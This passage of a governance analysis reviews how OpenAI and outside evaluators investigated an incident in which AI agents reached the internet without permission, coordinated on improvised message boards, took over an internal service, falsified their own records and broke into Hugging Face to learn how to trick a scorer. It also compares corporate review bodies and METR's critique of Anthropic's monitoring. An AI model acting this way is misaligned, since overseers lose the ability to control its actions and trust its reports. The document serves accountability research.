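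The full reports came out 36 days after OpenAI's admission, very fast compared with a British inquiry, which takes years. They also came out eight days before OpenAI released Astra, so the findings could in principle have affected the decision to release it. OpenAI had already paused some of its training by then. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that on 18 August the public still didn't know what OpenAI had told the agents to do.

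### What OpenAI found out about its own oversight

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), its staff had at least three chances to respond earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using such a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
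- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI's responders of 27 June had known about it eight days earlier, but the information didn't reach the people who decided that testing could resume.

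The technical report doesn't settle why. OpenAI left that to a separate review of how it responds to such incidents, which was still under way. OpenAI also accepted slightly different degrees of blame in the two publications it released that day. In the technical report, it conceded that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have".

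Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI published essentially none of its employees' reasoning. This is the most useful criticism of the report. The on-call staff may have lacked training, or they may have feared getting into trouble for stopping an expensive test. Each problem needs a different remedy, and outsiders can't tell which one applies. Mowshowitz also writes that in May the team decided not to tell its superiors. That may be true, but OpenAI has confirmed only that the team saw the activity and that the leaders responsible in July didn't know about it.

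There may have been other warnings. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents might be using other websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. Researchers who looked into the hijacking of a German website had suggested that OpenAI knew about that case by June.

### Six days and seven questions

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a full account of the review's terms, which is rare for company reviews. It could do so because OpenAI agreed at the outset to let the investigators describe them.

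OpenAI first planned for the team to spend two days on its premises, ending on 31 July, then invited it back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August. The team started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and got about 200 more before the first visit ended. OpenAI had selected all of these and later estimated that they contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. On the third visit the total rose to about 1,300, which covered a bit over 90 per cent of what the agents did on their main message board.

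The outside team learned only on that last visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records. If the team had gone home after the planned two days, it would have missed this and written its report from less than a third of the evidence, all of it chosen by the company under investigation.

OpenAI deserves credit for the invitations, but it was free not to send them. When the outside team proposed a broader set of data on 3 August, OpenAI at first preferred to proceed with the existing data because collecting more would take too long. The team's next draft, on 7 August, listed the missing data as a limitation. Five days later OpenAI offered a more complete set. The prospect of publishing that limitation may have helped change OpenAI's mind. If so, reporting limitations candidly gave the team some of the leverage that its contract did not.

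The scope was much harder to change. OpenAI started the period under investigation on 26 June, because an agent gained administrator access to an internal service that day, and ended it on 13 July, because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. This is sensible for a study of one attack, but it excluded the agents' misbehaviour in training since May and their later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which went on until 19 July. Within that period, virtually all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

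The second exclusion may matter more than it seems. Mowshowitz points out that at least one model in the attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July was from the Astra class, though not the version OpenAI planned to release. The end date therefore prevented the outsiders from examining the episode most closely related to OpenAI's next product. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the date for this reason, but an investigator free to set the scope would probably have wanted to look at that week.

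Within those dates, the team agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one. The other six resemble questions that METR had proposed for such investigations the day before the agreement. METR had also proposed asking whether an incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training, but the terms did not include those three questions.

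The agreement also barred the outside investigators from judging OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. They investigated the agents. Apart from the instructions to the agents, none of the seven questions concerns what anyone at OpenAI did, knew or decided, so only OpenAI investigated that.

### What the outsiders could examine

The team had deep access to technical evidence, the kind most outside reviewers find hardest to get. It received transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted, including the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. But its main sources did not include ordinary company records such as emails and minutes, which would have shown who knew about the warnings. The team had little reason to ask for these records, given its seven questions.

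The team also could not run the internal research model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too. That is a reasonable precaution after such an attack, but it meant the team could not rerun the model under different conditions to see what had caused the behaviour. The team could not search OpenAI's systems for data either, and had to ask the company for it.

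Many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the team had AI agents do most of the reading. These ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have detected it. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check.

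### Money, redactions and tone

METR does not take payment from companies for this kind of assessment, and it took none here. The team did accept free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. A non-profit can't pay salaries with these credits, so they are a weaker temptation than a fee. But the credits gave OpenAI some control over the work, because the team could not have analysed so much data without them or the higher usage limits that OpenAI granted on the second and third visits.

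OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad description of the scope and terms. When it did, OpenAI and the investigators looked for wording that would tell readers something was missing. If they could not agree on how to describe an important redaction, a statement on the first page was supposed to reveal that. According to the published statement, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

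Other reviewers could copy this clever arrangement. A company can still remove a fact, but hiding the removal of an important one is harder. The protection depends on the authors' judgement of what is important, and it doesn't cover questions that the terms excluded from the start.

The visible redactions are mostly about trade secrets. OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, out of more than a hundred in the team's private report, and the authors paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. That could be a legitimate secret, but an outside expert would want this context to judge whether the training had caused the problem.

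OpenAI commented on the drafts four times between 2 and 24 August, and the authors corrected errors but also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote they explain that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. They did not want the report to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they admit that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" in the drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims.

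METR acknowledges that some passages of its report may be gentler than they would otherwise have been. Few reviewers would put this in writing, and the admission makes the rest of the report easier to trust, but readers can't tell which passages may be affected. The usual limits on an auditor's income from one client wouldn't have helped, since OpenAI paid METR nothing for this work and METR depended on it for access instead.

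### An excellent precedent, or publicity?

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent for independent investigation, and they had reason to. OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still under way, shared raw records that companies normally guard, and twice extended the work when the data proved incomplete.

Critics replied in online discussions that nobody should call the result independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, limited the questions and kept the right to redact, and it could decline to invite the same people next time. On this view, OpenAI got the publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny. One critic wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. Several critics praised the authors and criticized OpenAI's terms.

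Some evidence suggests that the team reached its own conclusions. In July, OpenAI had written that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. An investigator who only wanted to please OpenAI could have repeated the company's first account. However, the correction did not embarrass any executive, and the terms gave the team no opportunity to investigate a question that would have embarrassed one.

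In its summary, OpenAI accurately described the outside work as an investigation of "model alignment issues", which doesn't imply that anyone had examined its management. It later relied on the report to answer a request from Congress. Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI on 10 August to release the agents' logs, and OpenAI's reply of 31 August referred him to its own publications and to the work of METR and Redwood. Representative Casar's office (2026) called the reply "insufficient" because it did not include the logs. Some of those logs could presumably help an attacker, so OpenAI may have been right to withhold them. But an outside report that OpenAI could redact is a poor substitute for the logs Casar requested.

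The report contains a great deal that OpenAI did not publish and openly describes its own weaknesses, so the critics go too far if they mean that it has no independent value. It sets a very good precedent for access to technical records. Calling it an "excellent precedent" overall is too generous, because if other companies copy its scope, they will keep judging their own managers while outsiders explain only what the agents did.

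### The plan of action

OpenAI's technical report ends with a four-part plan. The table separates what OpenAI described as working by 26 August from what it was still building.

| Area | In place, according to OpenAI | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Security | More barriers between risky tests and the internet | Better isolated test environments, continuous automated security tests |
| Monitoring | Required monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning in all training and tests where they use tools | Monitoring of all other work in which a model has tools |
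| Alignment | Some new training methods, already part of work on the next models | Training to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents |
| Incident response | Automated alerts, with staff expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Severity levels, a list of who must respond, rules on who can stop or restart a test |

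The technical report makes the plan look more complete than it was. Under the heading "Changes made", OpenAI lists a tool it "is developing" to shut down tests quickly. It also lists a protocol for reporting and handling misbehaviour by models, but all four parts of it were still in progress or yet to come. Reporting and handling misbehaviour was the least finished area of the plan, and it was the area in which OpenAI's staff had missed their chances in May, June and July.

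OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible but probably too favourable, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour in this incident. The next incident may look different. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the test continued after OpenAI received one on 27 June. The 30-minute rule addresses this problem directly and may be the most valuable item in the plan.

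The monitoring depends on models continuing to write down their reasoning in a form that people and other models can follow. Blumenthal's office asked whether technical changes to Astra would make its reasoning harder to oversee, and noted OpenAI's admission that Astra was harder to monitor. If that trend continues, OpenAI could do all the monitoring it promised and still miss the next attack, which would be means–ends decoupling.

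The plan would be hard for outsiders to check because it names no responsible officials and gives no completion dates. The outside team had no mandate to assess it. OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the remedies, but did not say whether either body had approved them or demanded changes. On the day of the report, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold until the company had more evidence that its safeguards worked. Two days later, the company restarted the large run for future versions of Astra. It may have collected that evidence by then, but outsiders had to rely on the company's own account.

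### The dismissals in October

On 1 October, five weeks after the reports, the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, had been a programme manager. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

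The three published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to the news site The Information, and denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR. They urged OpenAI to ensure its models can still be monitored and to honour its commitment to embed outside safety auditors in the company. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. They also wrote that OpenAI's handling of the matter was making current employees afraid to speak.

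The three researchers gave different accounts of why they were dismissed. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang wrote that OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter describes him as removing sensitive details from material before he shared it.

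OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

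OpenAI could be right. An employee who works with outside investigators handles many secrets and could easily share more than the company had agreed to. The company may also have legal reasons not to publish details about former staff. And the reason Wang says she was given has nothing to do with METR, which is weak evidence against the idea that OpenAI was punishing people for helping METR. But Korbak's account is specific, and OpenAI's public statements are too vague to refute it. Neither account settles the matter, and a finding by the Safety and Security Committee would be more convincing than posts on X from either side, especially if the committee had seen the evidence.

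Whatever the reason, the dismissals are likely to affect the next investigation. Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's data and relied on staff they described as "forthcoming and collaborative". Korbak says a security guard escorted METR's contact out of the building. An employee who saw this will probably check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question. That could reduce outsiders' access even if their written terms stay the same.

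### Scoring the two investigations

| Feature | OpenAI's own investigation | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger and timing | Fairly strong: reported within seven weeks of the attack and before Astra's release | Fairly strong: began eight days after disclosure and reported on the same day as OpenAI |
| 2. Appointment and removal | Weak: the company investigated itself, with board oversight | Weak: OpenAI invited the team and decided whether it could return |
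| 3. Independence and expertise | Strong expertise, little independence, some help from outside security advisers | Strong expertise, moderate independence |
| 4. Terms of reference | Moderate: the whole period from spring to July, but the missed warnings left largely to a later review | Weak: the agents' behaviour in a short period, and nothing on OpenAI's oversight |
| 5. Access | Strong | Fairly strong for transcripts, none to the main model |
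| 6. Power to delay or stop | Moderate: management paused work, but the investigators' own power is unknown | None |
| 7. Publication control | Weak: OpenAI decided | Moderate: OpenAI could redact, but the authors could signal important gaps |
| 8. Follow-through | Moderate: costly pauses and new monitoring, with the reporting rules unfinished | Cannot tell: no mandate to recommend or check remedies |

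OpenAI's own investigation was mostly substantive on technical safeguards, but only by a small margin. OpenAI gave up weeks of training on important models and spent heavily on monitoring. Most of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI, but a White House official separately knew about the delay to Astra, which the new security work helped cause. We cannot tell whether the investigation was substantive on how staff and managers handled the warnings. OpenAI disclosed the missed chances, even though this did not help its reputation, but it had not yet explained them.

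The verdict on the outside investigation is also "cannot tell", even though it was better research. OpenAI wrote that the investigation informed its own analysis, but nobody has identified a decision that OpenAI made differently because of it. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident, and a court could order the company to produce the on-call staff's emails and messages from June, which the outside team had no mandate to examine.

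## What happened to outside advisory boards and law-firm reviews?

METR and Redwood had deep access to OpenAI's agents but no mandate to judge its managers. OpenAI had earlier asked outsiders to examine its leaders' decisions, and other companies have done the same, through a standing advisory board or a law firm. None of the outsiders in the four cases below could stop anything themselves.

### Google's nine-day council

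In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on a military project. Google decided not to continue the work and wrote a set of AI principles (IT Pro, *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*). On 26 March 2019, it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to help with the hard questions those principles raised. Google (2019) wanted the council to offer "a diverse set of perspectives", and Packt Hub thought the company wanted people to see the council as an independent watchdog.

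Google chose eight members for the council, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti and the former diplomat William Burns. Exeter College, Oxford's *Professor Floridi appointed to Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (2019) lists facial recognition and fairness in machine learning among the council's topics. The members were to meet four times that year, starting in April, and a published report was expected at the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Google launches global council to advise on AI and tech ethics* (2019). Google promised to listen to the council but did not commit to following its advice.

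More than 2,000 Google employees signed an open letter asking the company to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, from the council because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Acquisti withdrew from the council within days. Google risked losing more members and fighting with its staff again if it kept James, but removing her would anger conservatives who were already accusing the company of political bias.

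*An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) introduced the council as a complement to Google's internal governance, but Google soon closed it. On 4 April 2019, the company added a note to the post saying that the council could not function as Google wanted "in the current environment" and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions.

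Google seems to have chosen members partly to balance political camps, as American presidents do when they pick commissioners. But it needed its own employees to respect the council, and it had apparently not checked whether they would. Whether or not the employees' objection was fair to James, the council ended before it had reviewed any products, so nobody can say whether its advice would have been good or whether Google would have taken it.

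### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI Ethics Board for about four years. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. Nine members later wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that, for a time, they had seen their influence in some of the company's decisions.

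The board then spent more than a year on Project ION, a plan for a pilot study of drones armed with Tasers. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), a majority recommended in the spring of 2022 that Axon not go ahead. The members included former police officials as well as academics, lawyers and activists.

A few weeks later, after a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop the drone anyway, for a purpose the board had never considered. It would place drones in schools and other likely targets of mass shootings, along with cameras that streamed live video. Rick Smith, the founder and chief executive, compared the drones to fire sprinklers. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that the board had "pleaded with the company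 to pull back" before the announcement. The Policing Project's press release *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) accused Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult the board.

Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reports that the board had 13 members, while The Markup reports a dozen. The same day, Smith announced that Axon was "pausing work on this project" to consult more widely (the Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). He presented the original announcement of the drone as an attempt to start a conversation.

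The resignations, or the threat of them, probably led Smith to promise a pause on the drone within a weekend, after a year of advice had failed to. But plenty of other people were criticising the drone, and he might have retreated anyway. He also promised only a pause. In 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a company that makes small drones for police and soldiers, and set up a new advisory group, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, which the old board had persuaded the company not to use. The technology may have improved since 2019, but the board's advice on face recognition, the best example of its influence, held only as long as Axon agreed with it.

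### WilmerHale and the dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and on 21 November OpenAI agreed to take him back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, formed a committee to oversee a review of what had happened. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, according to OpenAI's 8 December update (2023).

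The firm conducted dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents in three months. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs, together with the news that Altman would rejoin the board. These were the main findings:

- A breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to the dismissal.
- Concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances had not caused it.
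- The old board had acted within its authority, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side.
- Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The summary doesn't say whether Altman had misled the board, which is the question most readers would have started with. WilmerHale found that the board's public statement of 17 November accurately described its reasons. That confirms what the directors believed, but not whether they were right. The last finding, that Altman's conduct did not oblige the board to dismiss him, does not help much either, because a board can have good grounds to dismiss a chief executive even when it isn't obliged to.

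OpenAI released nothing else. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), the lawyers submitted a report that the company did not publish. But Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker article of April 2026, reports that the investigation never produced a written report. OpenAI's account is consistent with this, since it mentions only that WilmerHale "briefed" the committee several times. Lawyers sometimes advise clients to avoid written findings that an opponent could demand in court. If that happened here, later directors have no document to consult.

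On the day OpenAI published the summary, former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley wrote that they had told the investigators that deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. Toner gave examples in a podcast interview that May. Fortune (2024) highlighted her statements that the board had no warning before OpenAI announced ChatGPT and that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

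If Toner is right about the safety processes, the finding that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal is true only in a narrow sense. The directors may have thought they could no longer find out whether a product was dangerous, even if they did not think any was. For a board that is supposed to oversee safety, that is about as bad as believing a product is dangerous. Taylor nevertheless answered her by citing WilmerHale's conclusion that safety was not the reason, and readers could not look up the evidence behind it.

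McCauley testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she described a "toxic culture" in which others at OpenAI copied Altman's dishonesty, and growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board really oversaw the business. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) notes that such criticisms were not new. Toner and McCauley are not neutral, because they are defending a decision that cost them their seats. But McCauley spoke under oath, while the public has never heard what any witness told WilmerHale during its review.

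Alongside the review, OpenAI added three directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, and created new board committees and an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors. Altman gave up control of the Startup Fund in the spring of 2024. These reforms are useful, and WilmerHale may have suggested some of them, but OpenAI did not attribute any to a finding. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) described the board as trying to put a tumultuous period behind it, and the board largely succeeded for about two months.

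### Microsoft's two reviews

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, which the military could then check against its own AI targeting systems. Microsoft employees protested. The company conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm to investigate further.

Microsoft (2025) said on 15 May that these reviews had "found no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft conceded that it could not see what customers do on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

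*Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reported that Microsoft had not named the outside firm or released the firm's report, and would not say whether the reviewers had spoken to the Israeli military. Hossam Nasr, a former employee fired after a vigil for Palestinians at Microsoft's headquarters, called Microsoft's statement a "PR stunt". Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed it as a little bit of transparency.

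The finding came into question less than three months later. On 6 August, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Nine days later, Microsoft announced another review. This time it named the law firm, Covington & Burling, and promised to publish the factual findings.

Microsoft took 41 days to reach a decision. In a 25 September memo to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) wrote that the company had found evidence for parts of The Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, identify the customer as Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. They call this the first known case of an American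 technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war began.

The cut also left the military's other Microsoft services in place. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and it reportedly planned to take them to Amazon's cloud.

In May 2026, Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, also signed by Amnesty International and three other groups, complained that Covington had finished its review but the findings were still secret. Microsoft also had not revealed which services it had suspended. That month the head of Microsoft Israel left, as did several managers responsible for governance there. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) relays a report by the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli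 branch was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected that outsiders should not have to infer the link between the investigation and the departure of Microsoft Israel's head.

Microsoft published its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* in June. It adds almost nothing to the September memo's account of the facts and omits the departures in Israel, but it lists five follow-up steps. Microsoft is changing how it vets national security contracts before signing them, and it has opened a channel for employees to report misuse of its technology anonymously. The other three steps are vaguer. The company is "taking a closer look" at security clearances in some countries, will revisit its policies periodically, and will give employees more guidance. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it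 will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, interpreted these steps as a tightening of controls. That is fair, but the reporting channel is the only step employees could already use and test.

### The four cases on the eight features

These ratings are judgements. For Microsoft they cover the Covington review unless the table mentions May.

| Feature | Google's council | Axon's board | WilmerHale | Microsoft |
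|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger and timing | Cannot tell: closed before its first meeting | Strong: advised before the announcement | Weak: began after OpenAI had rehired Altman | Moderate: after press reports, with the services still running |
| 2. Appointment and removal | Weak: Google chose the members and ended the council | Weak: Axon set up the board and could ignore it | Weak: the directors who oversaw it had joined when Altman returned | Weak: the company chose the firm |
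| 3. Independence and expertise | Strong expertise, untested independence | Strong | Strong legal expertise, with OpenAI as the client | Strong legal expertise, but an unnamed firm in May |
| 4. Terms of reference | Broad and vague | Moderate: a promise to consult, which Axon broke | Cannot tell: unpublished | Moderate: one specific allegation |
| 5. Access | None yet | Fairly strong: over a year on the project | Strong | Moderate: company records, but no customer data |
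| 6. Power to delay or stop | None | None | None | None |
| 7. Publication control | Cannot tell | Fairly strong: members published their dissent | Weak: a short summary | Weak: a memo and a late summary |
| 8. Follow-through | None | Moderate: a pause of unknown length | Moderate: new policies, with no known link to the findings | Fairly strong: services cut off |

Google's council never conducted a review, so it can't be classed as symbolic or substantive. Axon's board was substantive on face recognition in 2019 but mostly symbolic on the drone, because the company received the board's advice and announced the opposite. It's unclear whether WilmerHale's review was symbolic or substantive, though it leans towards symbolic. The lawyers had excellent access, and Altman did not get his board seat back until they had finished, so they may have had a real chance to change the outcome. But OpenAI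 never released their findings, so outsiders can't compare them with the outcome.

### What people reveal by leaving

Until June 2022, outsiders could not tell whether Axon respected its board's advice or followed it only when it already wanted to do the same thing. The resignations settled much of this within a day, because people learned how the majority had voted and that Axon had bypassed the board when the company was in a hurry.

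A board that stays in place rarely reveals this much. Its members usually owe the company confidentiality, and they may reasonably think that a public complaint would cost them their influence. One would expect them to stay silent whether the company always listened to them or never did. Members of OpenAI's board committee, for instance, said nothing about its requests for delay until its chair had to testify.

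A resignation is also more believable than a press release because the adviser gives up access, some prestige and any hope of winning the next argument. Still, members who resign choose what to disclose, and those who stayed at Axon may have had a good answer that attracted less attention.

A board can also use resignation only once. Afterward, the critics no longer see the company's plans, and the company picks their successors. When Axon later bought a drone maker, most of the people who knew Project ION best were no longer advising the company. If an advisory board's charter let members publish a dissent and stay, the board could get some of the benefit of resignation without losing its critics, though few companies would be keen to agree to that.

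Google's dissolution of its council is much less informative, because the council had given no advice to ignore. It does show that Google was in charge, since the company needed only a short note to end a body it had presented nine days earlier as part of its governance. A charter with fixed terms would at least have made that awkward.

### Why pressure worked at Microsoft

Tama found that commissions formed in response to a crisis tend to achieve more, and the Covington review fits that pattern. But a crisis can't be the whole explanation, since Microsoft's May review also followed bad press and the WilmerHale review followed one of the best-known crises in the industry.

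The main change between May and August was in the information available to Microsoft. It is very hard for a cloud company to tell from its own files whether anyone has used its technology to harm people. The Guardian's allegation was easier to check because it was about a specific kind of data, one customer and a data centre in the Netherlands, and storage leaves traces in billing records. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its promises to customers. Covington never looked at the ministry's data, and a company that opened a customer's files whenever a newspaper criticised that customer would soon lose business. A review of this kind therefore more or less requires outside sources.

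The May review may also have interviewed the wrong people. If Microsoft's Israeli staff were not open with headquarters, as Globes suggests, interviews with dozens of employees could easily have missed important information. The later promise to examine security clearances supports this explanation, since an employee with an Israeli clearance may not be free to tell an American lawyer what a military customer is doing. This is an inference, because Microsoft has not explained why its earlier reviewers found nothing.

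Employees were also still protesting, and reporters with leaked documents could contradict a second reassurance as quickly as the first. OpenAI's directors faced less pressure in March 2024, because most of the staff had sided with Altman the previous November and hardly anyone outside the company had the evidence.

Microsoft arguably gave up very little at first, since the recordings were apparently gone before it disabled anything and it kept the larger contract. It may have lost more since then. Globes reports that the ministry wants a smaller contract when the current one ends in late 2026, and that its computing units have moved much of their work to Amazon and Google. Some of that work moved because those two companies hold a special cloud contract with the Israeli government, rather than because of Microsoft's decision.

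The Covington review was mostly substantive on the services to Unit 8200. It found evidence that earlier reviewers had missed, and a paying customer lost services as a result. We cannot tell whether the review was substantive on Microsoft's own leaders, because the published findings don't cover who at headquarters knew what. The joint letter says that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, approved the agreement with the unit in 2021. Microsoft says he did not know what kind of data the unit meant to store.

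## Do outside evaluators and legal duties make internal reviews more than symbolic?

Covington's findings about Microsoft reached the public only through Microsoft. A company can give up some of that control by letting outsiders publish what they see, and a government can limit it by law. Both had begun to happen by late 2026. Anthropic is the best case for studying outside publication because METR, the evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, published at least five reports on Anthropic's risks between March and November.

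### What Anthropic claims about its models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by 15 July. A long section deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings, roughly a model working against its developers where it could do great damage. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low to low, though it thought the evidence could still support the old rating.

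Its argument has eight main claims. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret and very unlikely to have a hidden, pervasive tendency to cause serious harm. A model might still misbehave in particular situations, but Anthropic expects little harm from that and thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. If a model were pervasively misaligned, Anthropic considers those safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work.

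So a lot depends on whether pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic cites four lines of evidence that it is: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of their alignment. By Anthropic's account, each line alone supports at most "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent. But if models can tell when someone is testing them, the tests of the old and new models could both be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its case.

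The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is about Claude models. The review may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it doesn't make the assessment more independent.

### METR agrees, for a less comforting reason

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

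This is a more serious problem for Anthropic than it first appears, because the argument from limited capability will stop holding as models improve, possibly with the next one. Anthropic would then need its monitoring to work, and METR had read examples, withheld from the public version, that made the monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR, people who read only the public report would not have known that they were too optimistic.

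Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, so they could judge the argument but not check the files behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review through, but it did so voluntarily, and there is no guarantee that it will do the same next time.

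The review came out on 20 October, more than three months after the cut-off date for the models it covered. According to METR's list of reports, METR had published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, four weeks earlier. The review came too late to be a check on the release of the models it discusses, though a review on this schedule can improve the next Risk Report.

METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning before, in its May review of the February report's section on automated research. That section covers the danger that AI will speed up AI development faster than anyone can control it. METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions. METR had also found in earlier research that people are bad at estimating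 such things.

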